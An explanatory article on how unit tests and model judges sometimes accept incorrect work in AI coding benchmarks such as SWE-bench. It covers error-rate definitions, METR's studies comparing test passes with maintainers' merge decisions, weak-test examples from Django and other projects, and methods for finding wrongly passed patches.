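# False-positive grading by unit tests and model judges in AI capability scores

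## How capability scores are graded and what a false positive is

A capability score summarises how well an AI model does a certain kind of work, such as repairing software or answering graduate-level science questions. An evaluator gives the model a fixed set of tasks, and the score is the share of attempts that a grader accepts. The grader is usually a set of unit tests (small programs that run the submitted code and check what it does) or a language model acting as judge. Both types of grader sometimes reject correct work, which is a false negative, or accept incorrect work, which is a false positive. Each false positive adds a failed attempt to the score as a success.

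Many people outside the AI laboratories rely on these scores. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement of draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, says that developers, companies that deploy AI and third-party evaluators run such evaluations. Business decision-makers and procurement specialists read the results. Scores also inform safety decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company was at the time using a coding benchmark to help judge whether a model had reached the "Medium" risk level for autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking catastrophic risks.

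Evaluators automate grading mostly because people are slow and expensive. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls human graders the gold standard for quality but notes that they often have to be experts, who are hard to find in large numbers. Code-based graders are fast, cheap and reproducible. Evaluators also want consistency, and automated grading applies the same criteria to every model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), gives both reasons. It also warns that evaluators who decide to automate tend to drift from the ability they set out to measure towards abilities that a machine can easily score. It advises them to check any automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

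### One coding task from start to finish

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the 2,294 coding tasks in *SWE-bench* from real repairs to twelve popular Python projects, in a format that is still widely used. These projects keep public records on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users report problems in issues. Developers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and the maintainers merge those they approve. Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests and kept merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They used the code changes from each pull request as the reference solution, often called the gold patch, and the test changes as the grader.

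One SWE-bench task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue reports that kernS, a function that turns text into a mathematical expression, crashes on the input (2*x)/(x-1). The model receives this issue and the whole repository (the project's folder of code) from before the fix. The median SWE-bench task has a 140-word problem description and a codebase of roughly 400,000 lines. The model does not receive the reference solution or the tests. It edits the code and returns a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove.

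Grading then runs without any human involvement:

1. The evaluation program resets the repository to its state before the repair and installs it.
2. It adds the tests from the original pull request.
3. It applies the model's patch. If the patch does not fit, the program tries to mend its formatting, and if that fails too the attempt scores zero.
4. It runs the test files that the original pull request had changed, and compares the results with two lists.

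The fail-to-pass list holds the tests that failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, so they test for the problem described in the issue. The pass-to-pass list holds tests that passed both before and after, and these check that a patch doesn't break something that used to work. The grader accepts an attempt only if every test on both lists passes, and a missing test counts as a failure. Jimenez and colleagues report the percentage of tasks resolved. The best model in their 2023 experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%. According to Anthropic, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software developers screened for OpenAI, have since risen from 40% to more than 80% within a single year.

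For the SymPy task, the original pull request added one line to the fail-to-pass test. The line calls kernS on the exact string from the issue and checks that the result equals 2*x/(x-1). This fairly tests the reported problem, but a patch that fixed the crash for this string and left similar strings broken would also pass. The median SWE-bench task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and only one fail-to-pass test, so the verdict that a model has solved the problem often depends on a single test.

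A grader catches a bad patch only if the tests exercise the case that the patch gets wrong. Jimenez and colleagues describe a task from Sphinx, a tool that generates documentation, in which a model edited the right function but made it behave as if a certain setting were always on. The patch failed because one of the tests ran with the setting off. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a task from seaborn, a plotting library, in which an incorrect patch from an IBM coding agent passed. The issue concerned missing values in either of two inputs, x and y, when the library fits a curve, but the test covered only the case where both inputs have missing values.

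The people who build and study these benchmarks know this. Jimenez and colleagues wrote in their original paper that running tests is not enough to guarantee that a model's code is reliable. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, points out that a patch can pass the tests and still introduce new bugs, so published scores may be too high.

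### Three kinds of model judge

Unit tests require code that can be run. Usually no program can determine whether an essay, a medical explanation or a research summary is right, so evaluators use a model judge, which is a language model that reads the answer and returns a verdict. Judges differ mainly in the information the evaluator gives them.

In the simplest arrangement, the judge is given the question, a correct reference answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the two answers agree. If the reference is "5.5" and the model wrote "eleven halves", a plain text comparison would reject the answer, while a competent judge would accept it. The judge does not need to be able to solve the problem, but it must recognise when two differently worded answers mean the same thing and when two similar ones do not.

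When a task has many acceptable answers, evaluators write a rubric, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines as a grading framework, developed with domain experts, that sets out discrete scoring levels and explicit criteria for each. The judge scores the answer against these criteria, and the evaluator then needs a rule for turning scores into a pass or a fail. Anthropic says the rule can require every grader to pass, a weighted total to reach a cut-off, or a mixture of these. With a lower cut-off, more wrong answers pass and fewer right ones fail.

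In the third arrangement, the judge has no reference and is given only the question and the answer, perhaps with a general instruction to decide whether the answer is correct. This is the easiest arrangement to set up, because nobody has to write a solution, but the hardest for the judge, which has to work out for itself whether the answer is right. A judge with no reference can also compare two answers and pick the better one. Evaluators use these pairwise comparisons to rank models, but both answers may be wrong.

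In all three arrangements, a model judge, unlike a test suite, can accept an answer on one run and reject the same answer on the next.

### Four outcomes

An attempt is either correct or incorrect, and any grader either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. For example, suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, of which 500 are correct. The grader accepts 460 of the correct attempts and 100 of the incorrect ones.

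| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempt | 460 (true positive) | 40 (false negative) | 500 |
| Incorrect attempt | 100 (false positive) | 400 (true negative) | 500 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

Here, a "positive" is a pass from the grader. "True" and "false" describe whether the grader's verdict is right, and judging that requires a standard other than the grader itself, such as a careful reading by an expert.

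In the example, the published score is the pass rate, p, which is 560 out of 1,000, or 56%. The true success rate, θ, is 50%. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of incorrect attempts that the grader accepts, here 100 out of 500, or 20%. The miss rate, m, is the share of correct attempts that it rejects, here 40 out of 500, or 8%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses terms from medical testing. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that a judge accepts, which equals 1 − m, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, which equals 1 − f.

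The score in the example is 6 points too high because false positives add 10 points and false negatives subtract 4. The grader graded 140 attempts incorrectly, or 14% of them. If the two kinds of error had been equally frequent, the score would have been exactly right despite many wrong verdicts.

### Four quantities under one name

The definition of the false-positive rate given above, accepted incorrect answers divided by all incorrect answers, is standard in statistics. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026), a study of the automatic graders that supply rewards in AI training, uses it too. Publications on AI evaluation, however, use "false positive rate" or a similar name for at least four different quantities.

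One of them is the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), the paper on DeepMind's program-writing system, reports this share as a "false positive" rate. For each of several problem sets, the researchers picked 50 problems that a model had apparently solved and checked one accepted program per problem by hand. On HumanEval 30% of these programs were wrong, on APPS 60%, and on the raw version of DeepMind's own set, CodeContests, 62%. After the researchers generated more tests and dropped the problems that had too few, the figure for CodeContests fell to 4%. They had let the model produce up to a million programs per CodeContests problem, and at that volume a test suite that accepts only one incorrect program in 10,000 still accepts about a hundred. So 62% of accepted programs can be wrong even when f is close to zero.

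Other authors divide by all attempts, correct or not. Ray also reports this figure, but avoids the confusion by calling it the "exploit rate". It is the share of all sampled answers that are incorrect but still earn a reward, which is the part of the published score due to false positives.

A fourth group of figures counts tasks instead of attempts, giving the share of tasks whose grader can accept a wrong answer. This number depends on how hard researchers look for such tasks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) studies training tasks in a format like that of SWE-bench. The researchers collected the distinct passing patches among eight samples from a model. Two families of language models then labelled each patch without seeing the tests or the reference solution, and a patch counted as a false positive when a counterexample confirmed that it was wrong. The researchers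 turned the counterexamples into 493 new tests across 143 tasks. Eighty samples would probably have exposed more weak test suites than eight did, so a count like this is best read as a minimum, though mislabelled patches can also inflate it. When two of the authors checked 15 of the supposed false positives without knowing the verdicts, one judged 10 of the patches incorrect and the other 12.

Applied to the 1,000 attempts, the four quantities come out as follows.

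| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate (f) | 100 of 500 incorrect attempts | 20% |
| Wrong share of passes | 100 of 560 accepted attempts | 17.9% |
| Wrong passes among all attempts | 100 of 1,000 attempts | 10% |
| Share of tasks whose grader can accept a wrong answer | depends on how the 100 are spread over tasks | not determined |

The figure in the last row can't be calculated from the example alone. Suppose the 1,000 attempts are ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. The 100 false positives could all fall on ten badly tested tasks, in which case the evaluator would have found wrong work accepted on 10% of the tasks. If there were instead one false positive on every task, the figure would be 100%. The pass rate would be 56% in both cases.

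The false-positive rate (20%) and the wrong share of passes (17.9%) are close here only by coincidence. If the same grader scored a weaker model that got only 100 of its 1,000 attempts right, with f and m unchanged, it would accept 92 correct attempts and 180 incorrect ones, and the wrong share of passes would rise to 66%. A reader who mistook that 66% for a false-positive rate would conclude that the grader had become far worse, when only the model had changed.

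A "positive" does not always mean a pass. OpenAI refers to a higher "false-positive rate" in the screening that produced SWE-bench Verified, where a false positive is a sound task that the screeners removed by mistake. To avoid confusion, every error figure from here on is labeled by type, and "false-positive rate" on its own always means f, the share of incorrect attempts that the grader accepts.

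## Three standards of a correct solution: passing the tests, meeting the specification, being merged

Anyone who counts a grader's false positives must first decide what makes an attempt correct. Three standards are common for code changes. Under the test standard, a patch is correct if it passes the hidden tests. Under the specification standard, it is correct if it does what the issue asks without breaking anything else. Under the merge standard, it is correct if a maintainer of the project would merge it.

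SWE-bench grades patches with hidden tests, so a false positive is impossible if a correct patch is defined as one that passes those tests. If a correct patch must meet the specification, then the incorrect seaborn patch that passed because the test covered only one pattern of missing values is a false positive. If a correct patch must be good enough to merge, even one that works perfectly can be a false positive, for instance if it duplicates a function the project already has.

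Applying the specification standard requires judgement, because few issues cover every case. METR's *Research Update* (2025), a small study by an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives an example from stdlib, a large JavaScript library. The issue asked for a function that runs given code once for each element of an array. The AI agent's version skipped missing elements and returned the array at the end, while the human version did neither. The issue did not specify either behaviour, and the tests did not check for them. METR's reviewer marked the core function as correct.

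*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, also grades patches on requirements that a programmer could infer from the issue and the surrounding code. For example, if an issue describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, a correct patch has to fix both.

Maintainers sometimes merge faulty code, so the merge standard is not simply a stricter version of the specification standard. When Cognition audited solutions that projects had merged, it often found overlooked edge cases, and once a security vulnerability. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged. Maintainers also reject working code for reasons unrelated to its quality. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 92 rejected pull requests that developers had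 made with the coding agent Claude Code, and in 12% of cases the project had chosen another solution.

### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that pass

In March 2026 METR published a comparison of the test standard and the merge standard. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx and one from pytest (a testing tool). These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier benchmark runs with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' pass rates on the 95 tasks were close to their rates on the full set.

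The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in a private copy of the project restored to its historical state. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason for any rejection. They also rated, from 0 to 100%, how far each patch had progressed towards being mergeable. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch, but a maintainer might recognise a human patch that the project had merged, or guess from the style that a model had written the code. METR also removed stray debugging files from the models' patches and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, both of which favoured the models.

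Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, to see how often these maintainers would reject them. The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47, or about 68%. METR then divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores need no such adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

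On average, the share of attempts that maintainers would merge was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. After the adjustment the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. METR's counts imply that about 57% of the attempts passed the tests, which gives these approximate results for every 100 attempts:

| | Unadjusted | Adjusted for the human baseline |
|---|---|---|
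| Attempts that pass the tests | 57 | 57 |
| Attempts that maintainers would merge | 22 | 33 |
| Gap | 35 | 24 |
| Passing patches that maintainers would not merge | 61% | 42% |

METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even after the adjustment. The averages give a somewhat lower adjusted figure, 42%. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reports the unadjusted range, from half to two-thirds depending on the model, but combines it with the adjusted gap of 24.2 points, which is on a different scale.

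The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it is unclear whether the project or that maintainer has unusually high standards.

### Which of the 296 patches had passed

METR states that the maintainers reviewed 296 AI-generated patches. An appendix lists how many of each model's patches had passed the tests: 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 for Claude Opus 4, 61 for GPT-5 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for a total of 265. The other 31 patches had failed the tests. *SWE-bench Scores Are Lying to You*, a post by AttractivePenguin on the programming site DEV Community, therefore appears to be wrong in reporting that all 296 had passed.

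The total therefore appears to include both groups. LeadDev and The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* both give the figure of 296 without claiming that every patch had passed. The study's statistical check on the order of reviews lists 329 patches that passed the tests and went to maintainers, but the 265 AI patches and 47 human ones total only 312, and the difference remains unexplained.

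The mistake does not affect the headline result, because METR left the 31 reviews out of its main analysis and assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. The reviews give some support for that assumption, since they covered 27 issues and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of them. However, METR did not choose the reviews at random. They came from a pilot and a later check.

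### Weak evidence about the trend

METR also found that, after adjustment, merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level (standard error 5.5). It shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR kept only the models that were state of the art at release. On scikit-learn, the trend went the other way. METR describes this evidence as only suggestive.

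*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a forum post about METR's data, goes further and concludes that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Its evidence is that a constant predicts each of the five merge rates from the other four with a smaller squared error (0.0100) than a rising line does (0.0129). Five data points are too few to establish that conclusion. Commenters also objected that the sample mixes top models with mid-range ones and leaves out later models that many programmers considered a clear improvement.

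A merge rate also doesn't show improvements that fall short of a merge. METR found that merge rates barely improved between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many attempts moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, so the 24-point gap does not measure current models.

### A smaller study with repair times

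METR had reached a similar result in August 2025 with a much smaller sample. It wanted to explain why experienced developers in one of its trials had worked more slowly when they used AI, even though it had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of the software tasks that take people an hour. One possible explanation was that automatic grading overstated how useful the models' code was.

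The researchers took 18 tasks from that trial, 15 from stdlib and 3 from Hypothesis, a Python testing library. Human developers had spent 20 minutes to four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks, and 38% of its attempts passed the human developers' tests (with a 95% margin of error of 19 points). METR staff then reviewed one randomly chosen attempt on each of 15 tasks, skipping the other three for lack of time. Four of the 15 attempts had passed the tests.

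None of the 15 was mergeable as submitted. The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem, and found them in the following shares of attempts:

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 attempts) | Passed the tests (4 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
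| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Linting is an automatic check for style violations and likely mistakes. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an attempt mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had already passed the tests. That is about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole task, so the patches had some value even though no maintainer could have merged them unchanged.

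This study is weaker evidence than the later one. The reviewers were METR's own researchers, who compared the agent's work with the human solution. METR calls their time estimates very rough, and the passing group contains only four attempts. Both projects are large and mature, with stricter requirements for documentation and testing than most software. The reviewers also penalised missing tests, whereas METR told the maintainers in 2026 to ignore them.

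### What dividing by 68% corrects

The two studies do not establish that half of all passing patches are wrong. That conclusion depends partly on the adjustment for reviewers' inconsistency, which corrects for only one of the two errors a reviewer can make.

A maintainer is a grader too, with a miss rate m and a false-positive rate f. Suppose that a share g of the passing patches deserves merging. The share that maintainers accept is then

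(1 − m) × g + f × (1 − g).

If all 47 human patches deserved merging, METR's maintainers accept 68% of patches that deserve merging. They accepted about 39% of the passing patches. Dividing 39% by 68% gives just under 60% as the share of passing patches that deserved merging, provided that maintainers never accept a patch they should reject. If they do accept some, this estimate is too high. The share falls to about 50% if they accept 10% of the patches they should reject, and to about 40% if they accept 20%.

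Studies of ordinary code review suggest that reviewers make both errors. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) analysed 49,694 reviews from the OpenStack and Qt communities. Between 15% and 37% of the patch revisions studied received both positive and negative scores. When the two sides were equally strong, the projects eventually merged the patch 71% of the time, so one reviewer's objection often doesn't prevent a merge. But in 70% of the divided cases, a positive score came before a negative one. If those projects had asked only the first reviewer, as METR did, they would have recorded many acceptances that another reviewer opposed.

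The baseline is also uncertain. With 32 acceptances out of 47, a 95% confidence interval for the maintainers' true acceptance rate runs from about 54% to 80%. The adjusted gap varies from about 16 to 29 points over that range. METR's standard error of 2.7 does not include this uncertainty.

The human patches may also be a poor yardstick. If maintainers recognised some of them as code already in their project, 68% is too high and the adjustment understates the models' performance. If some of the human patches had real faults, the maintainers were right to reject them and the adjustment overstates the models' performance. METR cannot tell these cases apart from disagreements about taste.

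The maintainers' progress ratings provide a check that depends less on a strict yes or no. They rated about 85% of the human patches at 80% or more, so they considered most of the human patches they rejected to be nearly finished. When METR repeated its analysis with 80% as the pass mark, the unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points, and slightly fewer than 60% of the model patches that passed the tests were at least nearly mergeable. Fussiness about final details therefore explains part of the original gap but leaves a large part unexplained.

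### Whether poor code quality shows a lack of ability

Many of the rejections in METR's 2026 study were for code quality problems, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that these rejections most likely reflect the maintainers' subjectivity, because good style is a matter of opinion.

In METR's 2025 study, one agent wrote a function for cutting text into pieces without splitting characters such as emoji. The function passed all 26 tests, and a reviewer judged it functionally identical to the human version. But the agent's code was longer, contained redundant checks and did not reuse a counting function already in the library. Maintainers would have more code to look after, although users of the library would never notice the difference.

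Other objections concern how the code will behave after someone changes it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task that required a single new function for printing all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. Both methods currently produce the same result, so no test of present behaviour could detect the difference. But if a developer later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The project's maintainer had made consistent use of the function a condition for merging.

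A valid objection to the code does not show that the model was incapable of doing better. METR says that it is not claiming a capability limit and that better prompts would probably remove many of the quality problems. In the 2025 study, the agent's instructions did not mention the project's documentation, so missing documentation may partly reflect what METR asked for. The instructions did tell the agent to run any linting steps the project had, but three of the four passing attempts still had formatting, linting or typing errors.

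FrontierCode tests this on a larger scale. Its prompts include the project's guidelines on testing, linting and style. Maintainers divide the grading criteria into blockers, which a patch must meet before they would merge it, and less important signs of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. On the harder FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These are weighted quality scores, and a patch that meets every blocker can still lose points, so the share of mergeable patches may be higher than the score. Patches that don't work also lower the scores. The results show that written guidelines do not make every patch mergeable, but not how much of METR's gap such guidelines would close.

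### One attempt without feedback

The models in METR's studies received no review comments on their patches. Human developers normally revise their work after review, and the 47 human patches in the baseline were the final versions that projects had merged. METR therefore compared the models' first submissions with finished human work, and it warns readers not to treat the comparison as one made under equal conditions.

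Watanabe and colleagues provide a rough idea of how much revision matters. They matched 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in early 2025 with 567 that the same developers made without it in the same projects. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Of those merged, 54.9% and 58.5% respectively needed no revision. Projects thus merged about 46% of all the Claude Code pull requests as submitted and 53% of the human ones, so a reviewer who judged only first submissions would have rejected nearly half of the human ones.

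Those figures do not refute METR's, because the developers who used Claude Code could choose which results to submit and correct them beforehand, and many of the projects were probably less demanding than scikit-learn. But the figures do show that people's work is also often not mergeable on the first attempt, and Watanabe and colleagues found only a small difference between the two groups once review was complete.

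A single attempt is a fair test of how often a company could merge a model's patch without further work, but a poor test of whether the model could resolve the issue with the help a new human contributor would receive. Current coding agents can respond to comments, and in the Watanabe study Claude co-wrote changes in 41% of the pull requests that needed revision.

### Rejections for broken function

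Under the specification standard, a false positive is a patch that passes the tests but either fails to solve the problem or breaks other code. METR's maintainers recorded these two faults separately from code quality and found both in patches that had passed the tests. The Decoder emphasises that many rejections were for basic functional errors, but LeadDev reports a developer's view that newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly no longer make them.

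The two accounts are compatible because the mix of failures changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches from it that passed without fixing the issue. More of Claude Opus 4's failures concerned only code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. A stronger model can therefore produce more functional false positives than a weak one, because more of its patches pass the tests.

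Only some of the rejected patches were functionally wrong, so METR's figures of 61% and 42% overstate the share of passing patches that the maintainers found broken. In the 2025 study that share was one in four, but four passing attempts are too few for a reliable estimate. Among the pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues examined, 102 of the 475 merged Claude Code pull requests (21%) received at least one bug fix between submission and merging, which suggests a substantial number of bugs. However, those pull requests had not all passed a hidden test suite, so 21% is not the share of passing patches that were wrong.

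Maintainers can also miss functional errors. METR could not run the projects' usual automatic checks on the old versions of the code, and it told the maintainers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. The maintainers therefore had little reason to look for bugs that appear only on unusual input. Researchers can find such bugs more reliably by writing extra tests and running them on patches that have already passed.

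The claim that half of passing patches are wrong is therefore roughly right for the five models METR studied, if "wrong" means that a maintainer would not merge the first submission. METR's evidence does not support the claim that half of the patches don't work.

### Where each standard is useful

The test standard suits frequent comparisons between models, where cheap and uniform grading matters most. METR says benchmarks still contain useful information for this purpose. But small differences in test scores can mislead. GPT-5 passed on 61 of METR's tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse.

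The specification standard is usually the most relevant for judging whether a model has a capability, including a dangerous one. A working program that exploits a security flaw is dangerous even if its code is badly organised and undocumented. A score would understate what the model can do if it counted poor style as failure, and would overstate it if it counted code that merely passes weak tests as success.

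The merge standard is better for estimating how much work a model saves a software team, though the estimate depends on how strict the team is. One commenter on *Are LLMs not getting better?* automatically merges every AI-written change to a personal project and deals with problems later, accepting worse code for speed. The maintainers of scikit-learn have good reason to be stricter, because many other programs depend on their code.

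## Why unit tests accept incorrect code

A developer who fixes a bug usually adds a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. The test confirms that this fix works, and it fails if a later change undoes the fix. It doesn't have to catch every mistake, because the developer and the reviewers also read the patch. A benchmark such as SWE-bench uses the test to grade a model's patch without anyone reviewing the code.

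Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a test that fails before a fix and passes after it distinguishes two states of a program. A test used for grading has to separate every correct patch a model might write from every incorrect one, but the developer who wrote the test had seen only one patch. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trace wrong passes on SWE-bench to this mismatch and distinguish two kinds of weakness in the tests.

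### Coverage gaps and semantic blind spots

A coverage gap is changed code that the tests never run. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how the function escape() formats special characters. A second function, urlize(), has to reverse that formatting before it processes web addresses, so the developers updated both functions. The coding agent Trae updated only escape(), so urlize() still reversed the old format. Trae's patch passed because the developers' test checked the output of escape() and never ran urlize().

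A semantic blind spot is changed code that the tests run, but only in cases where wrong code gives the right result. Suppose a function should square a number, but a faulty version doubles it. A test that uses 2 as the input runs every line and gets 4 from both versions.

Unit tests also accept incorrect code when they check too little of the result. In another Django task, looping over a paginator (an object that splits a long list into pages) should yield Page objects. The test converts each yielded object to a list and compares only the contents, so patches that yield plain lists also pass.

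Software can find coverage gaps automatically by recording which lines run, but to find a blind spot, someone has to think of an input on which the code goes wrong. Blind spots also seem to be more common. Li and colleagues made small harmful changes to the reference solutions of SWE-bench Verified and found that on 385 of the 500 tasks, at least one altered version still passed the tests. They examined 77 of these tasks by hand. The tests used too few inputs in 43, checked the result too loosely in 13, and ignored the surrounding environment, such as existing settings, in 6. In the other 15, the tests skipped a path through the changed code, the only one of the four causes that is clearly a coverage gap.

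### The Django password test

Yu, Cao and colleagues illustrate a blind spot with a task that asked for a change in how Django starts psql, the command-line program for PostgreSQL databases. The new code should use Python's subprocess.run function and pass the database password in an environment variable called PGPASSWORD. Python accepts only strings (text) as environment variables, so the reference solution converts the password with str() before storing it.

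The original test supplies the password "secret" and checks that PGPASSWORD contains "secret". Many agents wrote patches that store the password without converting it. On this input the conversion makes no difference:

| Password supplied | Reference solution | Patch without str() |
|---|---|---|
| "secret" (a string) | stores "secret" | stores "secret" |
| 123456 (a number) | stores "123456" | stores a number, which Python rejects |

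The test covers the faulty line but uses only string passwords, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. One of them came from Trae with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, which led the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the time.

It is debatable whether all 25 patches are wrong. Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise the issue as a request to reorganise the code, with no mention of numeric passwords. With these patches, a user who typed a numeric password without quotation marks in Django's settings would get an error, which is a reason to call the patches incorrect. But one could also say that the new test requires a precaution that only whoever wrote the reference solution thought of.

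Li and colleagues found a clearer weakness in the same test. The test replaces the call to psql with a stand-in that always succeeds, and it runs without PGPASSWORD already set. One of their altered versions doesn't check for errors and breaks when PGPASSWORD already exists, but the test still accepts it.

### Earlier evidence from program repair and short exercises

Researchers met this problem before language models could write patches. In the 2010s, automated program repair tools generated large numbers of small code changes and kept those that passed a project's tests. Researchers call a patch that passes "plausible" because it may still be incorrect. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) reports that a 2015 study by Qi and colleagues found that most plausible patches amounted to deleting the faulty feature. Another 2015 study found that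 only 11 of 84 plausible patches were correct when checked by hand. Wu and colleagues describe an even weaker arrangement, in which a tool repaired the PHP language's interpreter and the patched interpreter then helped to judge its own tests.

Those tools could run the tests while they searched, so they could fit a patch to them. The tests that grade SWE-bench are hidden, and Wang and colleagues warn that the older findings may not carry over. Hiding the tests prevents this fitting, but a wrong patch can still pass in other ways. The person who reports a bug, the developer who writes the test and the model that writes the patch are all likely to think of the same ordinary case, and a patch that handles only that case can pass.

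Later work on short programming problems showed how much additional tests can help. In the clearest case, DeepMind's 2022 AlphaCode study, the share of passing solutions that were wrong fell from 62% to 4%, although dropping problems with few tests contributed to the fall. EvalPlus, which Liu and colleagues published in 2023, also added tests to HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. It creates new inputs by altering existing ones, for example by removing or repeating an item in a list. Li and colleagues report that this lowered pass rates by 15–20%.

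Adding tests is harder for a large project. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *UTBoost* that a new test for a SWE-bench task has to go in the right place among many files and import the right parts of the project. EvalPlus cannot find that place.

### SWE-bench+ and leaked solutions

In *SWE-Bench+* (October 2024), Aleithan, Xue and colleagues reviewed the patches that earned SWE-agent with GPT-4 its passes on SWE-bench. The agent was marked as having resolved 286 of the 2,294 tasks, or 12.47%. Three authors independently compared the patches with the reference solutions and concluded that the agent's real success rate was 3.97%. Later discussions of weak tests often repeat this figure.

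Less than half of that fall comes from weak tests. The paper's counts break down as follows:

| Group | Patches | Percentage points of the score |
|---|---|---|
| No log confirming that all tests passed | 35 | 1.5 |
| Solution already given in the issue or its comments | 82 | 3.6 |
| Passed because of weak tests | 78 | 3.4 |
| Correct | 91 | 4.0 |
| Total | 286 | 12.5 |

Removing only the 78 patches attributed to weak tests would have lowered the score to about 9.1%. A leaked solution is a problem for a benchmark because the model may have copied the answer, but if the copied code is correct, the grader is right to accept it.

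Some of the 78 patches may be correct. Nine of them changed different files or functions from the reference solution, which doesn't by itself make a patch wrong. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches in which 45 differed textually from the developers' versions, and some of those 45 changed different places in the code.

Aleithan and colleagues also judged 25 of the agent's 112 passes on SWE-bench Verified, or 22%, to be incorrect or incomplete. The human screening that produced this subset had therefore not removed the problem.

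### Comparing a patch's behaviour with the reference solution

Reading patches is slow, and subtle errors are easy to miss. Wang and colleagues instead looked for tests on which a patch and the reference solution behave differently. They studied 877 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified from the agents CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that another file tests. Wang and colleagues first ran all the projects' existing test files, except tests of coding style, and repeated the tests to exclude unreliable ones. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference solution passed. This check alone lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

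They then applied a method that they call PatchDiff:

1. It finds functions that the developers' tests call directly and that lead to the changed code. Developers usually have definite expectations of how such functions behave.
2. It gives a language model, GPT-4o mini, both patches and the relevant code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
3. If a test fails with both patches, the model tries to repair it.
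4. It runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch and discards those with unstable results.

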